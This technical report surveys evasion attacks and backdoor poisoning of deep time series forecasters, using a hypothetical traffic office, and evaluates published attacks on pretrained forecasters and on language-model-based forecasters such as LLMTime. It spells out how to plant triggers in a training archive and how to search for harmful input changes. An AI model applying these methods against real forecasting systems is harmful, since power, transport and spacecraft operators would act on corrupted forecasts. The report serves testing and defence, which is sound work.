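# Adversarial Inputs and Backdoors in Deep Time Series Forecasting: Testing and Defence

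## Deep forecasters and the two kinds of attack

Time series forecasting is the prediction of a quantity's future values from its past values. For example, next week's electricity demand can be predicted from demand in past weeks, or traffic on a bridge from the last hour's counts. A deep forecaster is a neural network that makes such predictions. Transport planners, power companies, traders and spacecraft operators can all use deep forecasters, and a forecasting error can lead to a wrong decision about which generators to run or which roads to close.

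An attacker can corrupt these forecasts in two ways. In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a small change to a trained model's input to spoil the forecast or steer it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with training so that the model forecasts normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then produces a forecast the attacker has chosen. The two attacks require different tests because a model with no backdoor can still be easy to mislead with altered inputs.

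### A traffic forecaster and its training data

A hypothetical traffic office has 300 road sensors, each of which counts passing vehicles and reports every five minutes. The office's forecaster uses the last hour of counts from all the sensors, or twelve time steps, to predict the next hour. The office retrains it every few weeks on the newest data because road works and new housing change how traffic flows. These settings are ordinary. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences against backdoors, also uses forecasters that predict twelve steps from the previous twelve.

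Each sensor is one channel of the series. The window is the stretch of past readings the model takes as input, here 12 time steps by 300 channels, or 3,600 numbers. The horizon is the number of future steps the model predicts, also 12.

To train the model, the office needs many pairs of a window and the future that followed it. It gets them by sliding along the record one step at a time. The first pair has readings 1 to 12 as the input and readings 13 to 24 as the answer, the second has 2 to 13 and 14 to 25, and so on. Ninety days of data hold 25,920 time steps and yield 25,897 pairs. Neighbouring pairs share almost all their numbers. Except near the ends of the record, each reading appears in 24 pairs, 12 times in the input and 12 times in the answer.

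This double role matters for attacks on training. In *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019) give a small example in which a model predicts a company's quarterly profit from the previous two quarters. Changing the third quarter's figure alters three training examples, one in which it is the value to predict and two in which it is an input. Earlier methods for attacking regression assumed that the attacker could alter only the inputs or only the values to predict, so they do not fit a forecaster that builds its training examples from one continuous record.

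### Evasion

Training searches for weights that make the error small on fixed data. An evasion attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and searches over the input. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, draw this parallel for models that predict electricity demand. Their attacker alters only the temperatures in an online weather forecast that the utility downloads, without touching the model or the utility's own records. The traffic office is vulnerable in the same way wherever it uses data that somebody else produces.

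Write $x$ for the window, $f_\theta$ for the forecaster with weights $\theta$, and $\delta$ for the change that the attacker adds to the window. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, who attack large forecasters pretrained on data from many domains, put the attacker's problem in this form:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\;\sigma\,L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,r\big)$$

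$L$ is a distance between two trajectories, such as the mean absolute error, and $r$ is a reference trajectory. In an untargeted attack, $\sigma=+1$ and the attacker pushes the forecast as far from $r$ as possible, which only raises the error. In a targeted attack, $\sigma=-1$ and the attacker chooses $r$, for instance a trajectory with a rush hour that will not happen, and pulls the forecast towards it.

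The set $S$ is the perturbation budget. Without a budget the problem is trivial, since an attacker can ruin a forecast by replacing the whole window with arbitrary values. Zhang and colleagues limit both the share of time steps that the attacker may change and the size of each change. For one road sensor, a budget might allow changes of at most five vehicles to three of the twelve readings.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a widely used way to search for $\delta$. The attacker starts from a small $\delta$ and uses the gradient to find which direction to move each reading to increase the objective. The attacker then moves every reading a small step in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so PGD belongs to the white-box setting, where the attacker knows them. In the black-box setting, the attacker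 can only send inputs and read the resulting forecasts. To work within that limit, Chen and colleagues try training a substitute model on similar historical data and attacking that, as well as estimating the gradient from the answers to a limited number of queries.

None of these searches is sure to find the worst change. The problem is not convex, as Chen and colleagues point out, so gradient steps can end at a mediocre solution. A test can therefore show that a forecaster is vulnerable by finding a harmful change, but it may find none only because the search was poor.

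### Backdoors

An attacker who works on the training data faces a problem with two levels, because the victim still has to train on whatever the attacker leaves behind. Alfeld and colleagues write it as one optimisation inside another. With $X$ for the training record, $D(X+\delta)$ for the window pairs that the victim cuts from the altered record, and $C$ for the set of changes open to the attacker, it looks like this:

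$$\min_{\delta\in C}\;A\big(\theta^{*}(\delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^{*}(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D(X+\delta)}L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

The inner problem is the operator's ordinary training, with $y$ for the future that followed each window. The outer problem is the attacker's, and $A$ is the attacker's own loss, computed on the finished model. Everything depends on what goes into $A$. For a backdoor it has two parts:

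$$A(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f_\theta(x\oplus g),\,p\big)$$

Here $g$ is the trigger, $x\oplus g$ is a window containing the trigger, $p$ is the target pattern (the forecast that the trigger should produce), and $\lambda$ is the weight the attacker puts on that target. The left-hand part keeps the model accurate on ordinary traffic, so the office has no reason to distrust it.

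Solving this exactly takes a lot of computation, since each candidate change requires retraining the model. Alfeld and colleagues can write the gradient explicitly because their victim fits a linear regression, but this is not possible for deep networks. However, an attacker need not solve the problem exactly, or at all. For example, the simplest attack that Nguyen and colleagues test uses one fixed random trigger.

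To plant a backdoor, someone with write access to the traffic office's archive could pick a set of moments in the record and a subset of the sensors. Just before each moment, the attacker overwrites a few of those sensors' readings with the trigger, and just after it, overwrites the next readings with the target pattern, perhaps a steep fall in traffic. Nguyen and colleagues, following the set-up of BackTime, a 2024 backdoor attack on forecasters, add the pattern to the last reading before the trigger, so that the false traffic starts from a believable level. When the office next retrains its forecaster, the model learns to link the trigger to the fall from the training pairs that line up with those moments. The poisoning rate is the share of time steps (temporal) or channels (spatial) tampered with. The default rates in the *TimeGuard* tests are 3 per cent temporal and 30 per cent spatial,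 and the latter would mean 90 of the office's 300 sensors.

At this point, no live forecast has changed. To use the backdoor, the attacker must usually return and write the trigger into the most recent readings of the live feed. The attack therefore usually requires access to both the training process and the running model's input, and a defender who reliably blocks either one stops it. But if the trigger is a pattern that arises in normal operation, the operator's own data will set it off. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026), a write-up of a European Space Agency competition on finding hidden triggers, describes an attacker who knows what the telemetry looks like during a particular spacecraft manoeuvre and poisons the model to predict further occurrences of it. In traffic forecasting, the dip and surge around a football match could be such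 a trigger.

Access to training is easier to get than it may sound. Operators have to retrain or fine-tune spacecraft models regularly as conditions and mission phases change, and Kotowski and colleagues note that each round gives attackers another chance to poison the model. They write that an attacker can spoof the data at its source, tamper with it in transit, or change it on the servers that store it. An attacker can also plant a backdoor directly in the weights, which is a risk for anyone who takes a finished model from a contractor.

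An attacker with access to the live feed could mount an evasion attack without planting a backdoor, but would have to work out a harmful change for the current traffic, using either the model's weights or repeated queries. The permitted size of the change would also limit its effect. A backdoor attacker has done the hard part in advance by training the response into the model.

### Poisoning without a backdoor

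Some attacks on training data don't plant a backdoor. An attacker may fill the archive with errors to make the forecasts poor everywhere, or may want to give them a lasting bias. Alfeld and colleagues imagine an owner who shifts sales between quarters before selling the company, so that the buyer's model learns to forecast high profits. Neither attack uses a trigger, and the damage shows on ordinary inputs. The traffic office would find it by scoring the new model on data the attacker never touched, if it has kept some. A backdoored model passes that check because one of the attacker's two aims is to keep it accurate on ordinary inputs.

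Papers use the terms for these attacks inconsistently. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016) consider a forecaster with a fixed, known model and an adversary who changes the initial values that go into it. Despite the title, that is evasion as this report uses the term. Because titles can mislead, it helps to check whether the victim trains the model before or after the attacker acts.

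| | Evasion attacker | Backdoor attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Point of access | Live data going into the finished model | Training data or weights, and later the live data as well |
| Time of action | At each forecast under attack | Before or during training, then again whenever the attacker inserts the trigger |
| Knowledge needed | The weights (white-box), or query access or similar data for a substitute model (black-box) | Enough access to overwrite part of the training record; a fixed random trigger takes no knowledge of the weights |
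| Errors on clean inputs | The model's usual error and no more | Close to the usual error, by design |
| What persists afterwards | Nothing in the model; altered readings drop out of the window after an hour in the traffic case | The backdoor stays in the weights, and the poisoned records stay in the archive for the next retraining |

### What changes from labels to forecasts

Most of the methods come from work on classifiers, which assign an input to one of several categories, and especially from work on images. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) describe a network that correctly labels a coffee bean as Robusta from its spectrograph, a series of measurements. After a small change to the series, the network labels the bean as Arabica, the more valuable kind. They formally define the attack as finding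 the smallest change that alters the label, and an attempt either succeeds or fails.

A forecast has no such line to cross, so it is unclear whether an attack has worked if the office's model predicts 410 vehicles instead of 400. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, therefore don't require the output to equal the attacker's target. Their attacker minimises the distance between the two, subject to a limit on the size of the input change. The damage is a matter of degree, and whether an attack "succeeds" depends on the threshold someone chooses.

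Some forecasters give a probability distribution over future paths instead of a single trajectory, which further complicates the attack. The attacker has to target a summary of that distribution, such as the expected value ten steps ahead, which the model can only estimate by drawing many sample paths. To get a usable gradient, Dang-Nhu and colleagues rewrite each random draw as a mean plus a standard deviation times a noise term that does not depend on the input. This makes each sampled path a differentiable function of the readings, which allows gradient search. They found this more effective than the main alternative, which treats the network as a closed box and produces gradient estimates with high variance.

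The true future is also unknown at the moment of attack. An image of a cat already has a correct label, but at eight o'clock nobody knows the traffic at nine. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the model's own forecast on the unaltered window as the reference $r$. An untargeted attack of this kind drives the forecast away from what the model would otherwise have predicted, but not necessarily away from the truth, so it may accidentally improve a forecast that was already wrong. At $\delta=0$ the distance between the forecast and the reference is zero, its lowest possible value, so the squared error has zero gradient there and a gradient search that starts from the unaltered window cannot move. Testers have to start the search from a small random change instead.

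A backdoor attacker can write both the trigger and the "future" that follows it into the archive. Nguyen and colleagues require the live trigger to use only information available up to the moment of the forecast, which rules out triggers that depend on later values.

Successive forecasts share readings because their input windows overlap. A count from eight o'clock stays in the traffic model's input for twelve forecasts in a row. If a tester computes the best attack for each window separately, the same sensor may end up reporting two different counts for the same five minutes, which an attacker on a single data feed could not achieve. In training, the overlap makes the distinction between poisoned and clean samples less clear. If an attacker writes four readings of trigger and twelve of target pattern into the record, 39 different training pairs contain at least one altered reading. Only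 one of them has the trigger at the end of the window and the target pattern filling the horizon, while the other 38 hold fragments. This does not happen in image datasets, where altering one photograph leaves the others unchanged.

Finally, an attacker can exploit the dependence between channels. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, describe an attack that changes the forecast for a target series without altering that series. The attacker may alter only a small number of the other series, and no reading by more than a fixed amount. In the office's case, someone could distort the forecast for a bridge by tampering with readings from the ramps upstream, and checking the bridge's own sensor would find nothing wrong.

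A backdoor attacker, by contrast, poisons a subset of the channels and wants the forecasts for the rest to stay the same. Averaging the error over 300 sensors can easily hide large errors on a few of them.

### Clean error and triggered error

Researchers evaluate backdoored forecasters with two numbers. Clean error, written MAE_C, is the mean absolute error on untouched inputs, the average gap between the forecast and the true future. Triggered error, written MAE_P or MAE_A, is the average gap between the forecast on a triggered input and the attacker's target pattern. A low triggered error is bad for the operator because it means that the forecast follows the attacker's pattern closely.

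Classifier studies use a simpler measure, the share of triggered inputs that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. *TimeTrojan*, the attack in *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022), reaches 100 per cent in most of its test cases with no loss of accuracy on clean samples. For forecasters, the clean and triggered errors have to be read together. Nguyen and colleagues planted the BackTime backdoor in three types of forecaster on PEMS03, a road traffic dataset. With no defence in place, they measured an average clean error of 17.6 and an average triggered error of 14.2. On average, the triggered forecasts were therefore closer to the attacker's pattern than the ordinary forecasts were to the real traffic.

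A rise in triggered error does not prove that a defence has removed the backdoor. A defence that makes all of the model's forecasts poor will also make them miss the attacker's pattern. Nguyen and colleagues call such results "false wins", and the accompanying rise in clean error reveals them. Conversely, when the target pattern resembles ordinary traffic, even a model with no backdoor will come close to it, so a low triggered error is little evidence of a backdoor. The sensible baseline is the error of a model trained on clean data and run on the same triggered inputs.

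### How old the two literatures are, and whether anyone has done this

Evasion attacks on deep time series classifiers date from early 2019. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) appeared in February, followed in March by the paper by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, who found only one earlier attack, on a nearest-neighbour classifier. Attacks on forecasters go back at least to the 2016 attack on linear models, and in April 2019 Chen and colleagues misled neural networks that forecast electricity demand. The usual starting date, however, is 2020, when Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked probabilistic models. Backdoors came later, with *TimeTrojan* in 2022. In the same year, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022) used a generative model to make triggers for time series classifiers, aiming for stealth and a high success rate. BackTime brought backdoors to forecasters in 2024. Nguyen and colleagues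 describe their 2026 evaluation of defences as the first systematic one for forecasting.

No confirmed case of either attack on a deployed deep forecaster appears to be public as of October 2026. The evidence of harm comes from experiments. Chen and colleagues produced the higher operating costs and power cuts in simulations on real demand data. Kotowski and colleagues planted all 45 of the competition's triggers themselves, to imitate a threat that a project funded by the European Space Agency had identified.

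It is hard to say how reassuring this is. An untriggered backdoor produces no bad forecasts for the operator to investigate, and a bad forecast can have many innocent causes. Kotowski and colleagues warn that apparent poisoning in spacecraft data may be natural drift, a new sequence of commands or an unusual manoeuvre. This ambiguity also helps the attacker, since a traffic office that gets one absurd forecast will probably blame a faulty sensor.

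## Measuring the damage small input changes can do

Because there are no confirmed attacks to learn from, operators who want to know how easily someone could mislead a forecaster have to attack it. They first decide whether the attack should increase the error or produce a particular false forecast. They then set a perturbation budget, which limits how much the input can change, and choose a method to search for a harmful change within it. Finally, they choose a metric for the damage. Published studies differ on all these choices, so a result such as "the error rose by half" is hard to interpret without knowing the budget and the attack.

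### An attack worked out by hand

Suppose a forecaster looks at four past values and predicts the last value plus the last change. If the readings are 10, 12, 13 and 15, the last change is 2 and the forecast is 17. Written as a formula, the forecast is

$$f(x)=x_4+(x_4-x_3)=0\cdot x_1+0\cdot x_2-1\cdot x_3+2\cdot x_4$$

so the model's weights on the four values are (0, 0, −1, 2). Nobody has tampered with this model. It simply extends the latest trend.

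An attacker wants the highest possible forecast and may move every value by at most 0.5. Changing the two oldest values does nothing. Lowering the third from 13 to 12.5 adds 0.5 to the forecast, and raising the fourth from 15 to 15.5 adds 1, which brings the forecast to 18.5. No permitted change does better. A linear forecast shifts by the sum of each weight times its change, and that sum is largest when every change uses the whole allowance $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

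$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\Big|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big|=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=0.5\times 3=1.5$$

If the attacker could alter only one reading, the best choice would be the last one, for a shift of 1.

Random errors of the same size shift the forecast much less than an attack. If each reading moves by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, the forecast shifts by about 0.54 on average, because the errors often cancel. With a window of $n$ equally weighted readings, the attacker's shift grows in proportion to $n$, while the typical random shift grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. A forecaster that works well with noisy sensors may therefore still be easy to attack, and a test should include random noise of the same size for comparison.

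The damage can also grow with the forecast horizon. Extending the same trend $h$ steps ahead gives $(1+h)x_4-hx_3$, which the attacker can shift by $0.5\,(2h+1)$, or 1.5 at the first step and 12.5 at the twelfth.

### Searching with gradients and with queries

A deep network has no fixed weight for each reading, since the effect of one reading depends on all the others. Close to a given window, though, the gradient does the same job as the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes it once and moves every reading by the full allowance:

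$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),r)\big)$$

Adding this step pushes the forecast away from the reference $r$. To pull the forecast towards a target, the attacker subtracts the step instead. On the hand-worked model, one step gives the best possible change because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient may change direction as the readings change, so one large step can overshoot.

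PGD addresses this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. On the hand-worked model, steps of 0.2 bring the change in the last reading to 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.6, which PGD cuts back to 0.5. The extra steps don't help in this example, but they usually do when the function is curved. Both methods are still in everyday use, and *GENADA* (2026), a paper on attacking time series classifiers, lists them among the standard baselines.

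An attacker without the model's weights can change the input and watch the forecast. The Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA) picks a reading at random, raises it by a fixed step, and keeps the change if the forecast moves in the direction the attacker wants. If not, it tries lowering the reading, and if that fails too, it leaves the reading unchanged. With a step of 0.5, SimBA finds the best attack on the hand-worked model in eight queries, including one for the unaltered window. SimBA can also change many readings together, for example by adding a smooth wave across the window or a wavelet, which is a pattern confined to one stretch of it. Zhang and colleagues found wavelets the most effective of these on pretrained forecasters and smooth waves the least.

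Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient from queries. It nudges a reading up and down, compares the two forecasts, and repeats this for other readings. For a window of 128 readings, a full estimate takes 256 queries. Zhang and colleagues allowed 500, too few for two full estimates, which may be why ZOO was the weakest attack in their tests.

Another route is to compute the change with a gradient attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), changes computed on one forecaster raised the mean squared error of three others by an average of 4.1 to 5.8 per cent on electricity transformer data, depending on the attack. PGD raised the error least and FGSM raised it more, perhaps because PGD's many steps fit the change too closely to the substitute. The study mainly aims to keep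 changes consistent across overlapping windows, and that restriction may also have limited the damage.

### From classifiers to forecasters

Early work used these methods on classifiers. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found in 2019 that changes computed on one classifier can mislead another, according to *INTARG* (2026). In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2020), Karim, Majumdar and Darabi trained a second network to turn ordinary series into misleading ones. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports that they used it against several classifiers. Forecasting received less attention, and *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks on energy forecasters, still called it less explored.

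Testers mostly attacked forecasters with the methods used on image classifiers, replacing the classifier's loss with a forecasting error. For probabilistic forecasters, which generate forecast paths by random sampling, they also needed the rewritten sampling step that Dang-Nhu and colleagues introduced in 2020. This step lets an attacker raise or lower a chosen summary of the forecast so that the model overestimates or underestimates.

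### Misleading one series through the others

The indirect attack of Liu, Park and colleagues, published at the ICLR conference in 2023, builds on the same objective. Let $z$ be the future path the model draws, $\chi(z)$ the statistic the attacker cares about, such as traffic on the bridge an hour ahead, and $t$ the value the attacker wants it to take. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|\mathbb{E}[\chi(z)\mid x+\delta]-t\big\|^2\quad\text{with}\quad|\delta_{i,t}|\le\eta,\quad s(\delta)\le\kappa,\quad\delta^{\mathcal I}=0$$

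Here $\eta$ caps the change to any single reading, $s(\delta)$ counts the series that the attacker changes, $\kappa$ limits that count, and $\delta^{\mathcal I}=0$ means that the target series $\mathcal I$ are unchanged. The limit on the count makes the problem hard because the attacker must choose which series to change. The traffic office has 299 sensors besides the bridge, and there are about 19 billion ways to choose five of them.

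Liu, Park and colleagues therefore approximate the answer. They first let PGD alter any number of series, including the target. They then add up the absolute changes in each of the other series, keep the changes to the $\kappa$ series with the largest totals, and set all other changes to zero. In one of their examples, altering the fifth series moves the forecast for the first well away from its true value.

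This shortcut is fast, but it can miss better attacks because PGD optimises the remaining changes together with others that the final step deletes. A tester can improve on it by running PGD again on only the selected series.

Liu, Park and colleagues also developed a probabilistic version of the attack that chooses at random which series to alter. The attacker uses gradients to tune each series' probability of being chosen, while keeping the expected number of altered series at or below $\kappa$. They report that this did more damage than the fixed selection in some cases. They found that attacks designed for a single series worked poorly on multivariate models, so a tester who runs only single-series attacks on the office's forecaster would underestimate the risk.

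### Six pretrained forecasters under attack

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest published test of pretrained forecasters. They tested six time series foundation models, which can forecast unfamiliar series without further training: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. The eight datasets covered road traffic, cloud computing, electricity, transformer temperatures, sales, weather, solar power and births. Each model forecast one series at a time from 128 past readings, in most cases 48 steps ahead. The PGD attack ran for 300 iterations.

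The tests used sixteen budgets, combining four limits on the size of each change with four shares of the window that could be altered (25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent). When the attacker could alter only part of the window, it changed the most recent readings.

To compare models with different ordinary accuracy, Zhang and colleagues defined the relative error deviation (RED). For an untargeted attack it is

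$$\mathrm{RED}=\frac{E_{\text{attacked}}-E_{\text{raw}}}{E_{\text{raw}}+c}$$

where $E_{\text{raw}}$ is the error on the unaltered window, $E_{\text{attacked}}$ is the error after the attack, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values. The search uses the model's own forecast as its reference, but the score has to use the true future, since a forecast's distance from itself is zero. A RED of 0 means no effect, 1 means that the error doubled, and 30 means that it reached 31 times its original size.

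The table gives the lowest and highest results across the eight datasets, each an average over all sixteen budgets.

| Model | RED under PGD | RED under SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | not run | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | not run | 0.52 to 2.50 |

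PGD increased TimesFM's error by about 15 to 49 times the raw error, while the increase for the other three models that PGD could attack never reached twice the raw error. TimesFM was also the worst affected by SimBA on most datasets, but by a much smaller margin.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RED can exaggerate the damage when the raw error is very small, so they also plot absolute errors. Some of the TimesFM figures can be roughly converted back. On births, a RED of 30 means the error rises from about 2 per cent of the series' average level to about 60 per cent. On solar power, a RED of 49 means it rises from 36 per cent to roughly 18 times the average level. A power company might act on a demand forecast with an error as large as the one on births, but an operator would reject the solar forecast on sight. The attack that maximises error is therefore not always the one an operator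 should worry about most.

### When a failed gradient attack is misleading

SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD on all eight datasets, even though it uses no knowledge of the model's weights. On weather data, SimBA raised the model's error by 41 per cent, compared with only 4 per cent for PGD under the same budgets. Testing with PGD alone would make TimeMoE look like one of the safest models in the study.

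PGD should not do less damage than SimBA if both searches work properly. An attacker who knows the weights can ignore them and run SimBA, so the best white-box attack is at least as harmful as the best black-box one. When PGD does less damage, it has failed to find harmful changes that exist.

Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is TimeMoE's mixture-of-experts design, in which a gate sends each part of the input to a few of many sub-networks. A small change to the input can switch the gate to different sub-networks and make the forecast jump. The gradient describes only the smooth changes between these jumps, so PGD, which follows the gradient, is poor at finding them. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation by removing the gate. Whatever the cause, a tester who ran only PGD would have approved a model that an attacker with less knowledge of it could damage more than PGD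 did.

Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort readings into discrete bins before processing them, which leaves no usable gradient, so Zhang and colleagues did not run PGD on them. The results for these two models come from one query-only attack, so they don't show whether either model would resist a white-box attacker. The evidence that UniTS is robust is stronger, because its forecast error rose modestly under PGD and hardly at all under SimBA. Zhang and colleagues credit its pretraining on several tasks at once, but results from a single model can't separate the effect of that pretraining from the effects of its other features.

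Even where gradients are available, no one attack is always best. In *Fre-CW*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their attack with older ones on PatchTST, a transformer-based forecaster. They claim that theirs raises error more, but their results support this on only one of the two datasets. There, Fre-CW raised the mean absolute error from 0.336 to 0.552, while PGD raised it to 0.514. On the other dataset, PGD reached 0.531 and Fre-CW only 0.498. A sensible test runs several attacks on every window and reports the worst result.

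### How small the changes were

Zhang and colleagues' main results do not justify their claim that "even minimal perturbations" can cause large and controllable changes in a forecast. The attacker could alter 80 of the 128 readings on average across the sixteen budgets, and the latest 32 under the smallest budget.

The limit on each change is harder to interpret, because it is a multiple of the window's variance. Variance is in squared units, so the actual change a setting allows depends on the units of measurement. Suppose a road sensor's counts have a standard deviation of 20 vehicles. The variance is 400, and the smallest setting, 0.25, allows a change of 100 vehicles, or five standard deviations. If the office records the same counts in hundreds of vehicles, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the variance is 0.04, so the same setting allows a change of 0.01, or one vehicle.

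Setting the limits as a multiple of the standard deviation would avoid the problem. When a window's variance is 1, its standard deviation is also 1, so the limits run from a quarter of a standard deviation to a whole one. Changes that large to at least the latest quarter of the window could be easy to see on a chart. The study shows that some pretrained models fail badly under the same rule that others withstand. It does not establish how little an attacker needs to change, and its RED figures are hard to compare across datasets.

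A perturbation budget measured in vehicles would be more useful to the office. The tester could look up how much readings from neighbouring sensors normally differ and allow changes of that size. This would not show whether an attacker could make such changes in real time while keeping the readings plausible.

### Position, context length and model size

Zhang and colleagues also looked at which readings matter most by computing the gradient for each position in the window and recording the 25 largest. These clustered near the end of the window, next to the first forecast step, as in the hand-worked model. Moirai was also sensitive at certain fixed positions, possibly because it processes the window in blocks. An operator who can protect or check only part of the input should start with the newest readings.

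Longer input windows made ordinary forecasts more accurate but increased the damage from attacks. When PGD could alter half of the window, lengthening it from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under attack more than sevenfold. However, this also raised the number of readings the attacker could alter from 64 to 256. The comparison therefore does not show that a longer window is riskier when the attacker can reach only a fixed number of readings, such as the last hour of a feed.

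Larger models were generally more vulnerable to PGD. The exception was TimesFM, whose 200-million-parameter version was more vulnerable than its 500-million-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger version's poor forecasts even without an attack, which make the relative increase in error look smaller. Model size had no consistent effect under SimBA. Larger models may give a gradient-based attack more to exploit without being much easier to attack without access to their gradients.

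Short-term forecasts usually had a higher RED than long-term ones. This may be partly because RED divides by the raw error, which is larger for long-term forecasts. Moirai was again an exception and became much more vulnerable in long-term forecasts.

### Steering a forecast to a chosen shape

A targeted attack can do harm with a forecast that looks normal. Zhang and colleagues build their targets from the model's own forecast $\hat{x}_\tau$:

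$$y_\tau=a\,\hat{x}_\tau+c(\tau)$$

Setting $a=2$ doubles the forecast and $a=-1$ flips its sign. A term $c(\tau)$ that grows steadily adds a drift, and one that applies only to certain steps shifts the forecast only at those steps. The targeted version of RED is the share of the distance to the target that the attack closes, so 1 means the forecast reached the target exactly and a negative value means it moved further away.

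PGD closed 58 to 80 per cent of the distance to the target for TimesFM, and 32 to 64 per cent for Moirai, when the target scaled, flipped or tilted the whole forecast. Targets that changed only part of the forecast were harder to reach, and PGD closed 27 to 47 per cent of the distance for TimesFM. Gradient search again worked poorly on TimeMoE, where PGD closed at most 23 per cent on whole-forecast targets and sometimes moved the forecast away from the target, while SimBA closed 38 to 60 per cent. A larger budget did not always help, because beyond some point the attack overshot its target.

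Attacks mostly failed to steer UniTS's forecasts, but the scores need checking. On targets that move part of the forecast, SimBA scored between about −2 and −5, which would put the attacked forecast several times further from the target than the original forecast was. SimBA keeps only changes that improve its objective, so it should never end up further from the target than it started. Either the reported error differs from the distance the search was reducing, or a later step, such as cutting the changes back to the budget, reversed the improvement.

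Fre-CW was designed for targeted attacks. It adapts the Carlini and Wagner attack on image classifiers, which jointly minimises the size of the change and the failure to reach the goal. Feng and colleagues replace the classifier's goal with the squared distance between the forecast and the target. They add a second loss, computed after a Fourier transform, which breaks a series into waves of different frequencies. This loss penalises frequency differences between the altered and original inputs, and between the forecast and the target. After each step, the attack cuts the changes back to a limit of 0.25 on normalised data.

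Feng and colleagues tested Fre-CW on PatchTST and on DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, across six datasets. On weather data, the mean absolute distance between PatchTST's forecast and the attacker's target was 0.216 with no attack, 0.125 under PGD and 0.086 under Fre-CW. On ETTh1, one of the electricity transformer datasets, the distance fell only from 0.420 to 0.340. Most of the improvement over FGSM and PGD came from the adapted Carlini and Wagner attack, and the frequency loss added a little more.

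The choice of target limits how well these results measure harm. The target was the true future with each value increased by 10% of its magnitude, and a real attacker could not know the true future in advance. The target is also so close to the truth that a model hitting it exactly would probably forecast better than an unattacked one. The experiment measures how precisely an attacker can steer a model. A test of harm would need a target that leads to a bad decision, such as a traffic forecast with no rush hour.

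### Language models and newer forecasters

Some forecasters use a language model. LLMTime, for example, writes past readings as digits and has a general model such as GPT-4 continue the sequence. Outsiders usually cannot access the weights of such models, so *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) develops an attack that needs only queries. The attack adds a small random signal to the input window, checks whether the forecast moves towards a target of pure noise, and estimates a gradient from the difference. It then moves each reading by 2 per cent of the dataset's mean.

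This search is crude. The published formula divides a single change in the loss by each part of the random signal, so the estimated direction either follows that signal's pattern of ups and downs or exactly reverses it. A more careful search could well do more damage.

The results varied widely. On Istanbul traffic data, the attack raised the mean absolute error of LLMTime with GPT-4 by 56 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for random noise of the same strength. The error of TimeGPT, a large model pretrained on time series, rose by 51 per cent on exchange rates but only 3 per cent on ETTh1. In a few cases, including LLMTime with Mistral on weather data, random noise did slightly more damage than the attack, although Liu, Jiang and colleagues write that the attack did significantly more damage across all models and datasets.

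They also attacked two conventional deep forecasters, generally with less effect. On the traffic data, GPT-4 was more accurate than one of them, iTransformer, before the attack but less accurate after it. GPT-4's error rose from 0.779 to 1.214, while iTransformer's rose from 0.995 to 1.034.

These language models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results may not hold for current ones. As of October 2026, there appears to be no comparable public attack study of newer foundation models such as Chronos-2. *EIDOS* (2026), which presents a new foundation model, reports that the model's normalised error rose from 0.547 to 0.720 when random noise reached 0.8 standard deviations. Chronos-2 was more accurate on clean inputs, but its error rose faster and ended up higher. This comparison comes from the developers of the competing model, and as the hand-worked example shows, tolerance of random noise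 is weak evidence of tolerance to a chosen change.

### Faults that nobody designed

Inputs also go wrong without an attacker, as when sensors freeze, readings arrive late or conditions change. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) criticises adversarial changes as "mathematical objects without physical meaning" and argues for testing named failures instead. The criticism is fair if the aim is to predict ordinary breakdowns. It matters less for security, because an attacker who can write to the feed can enter numbers that have no physical cause.

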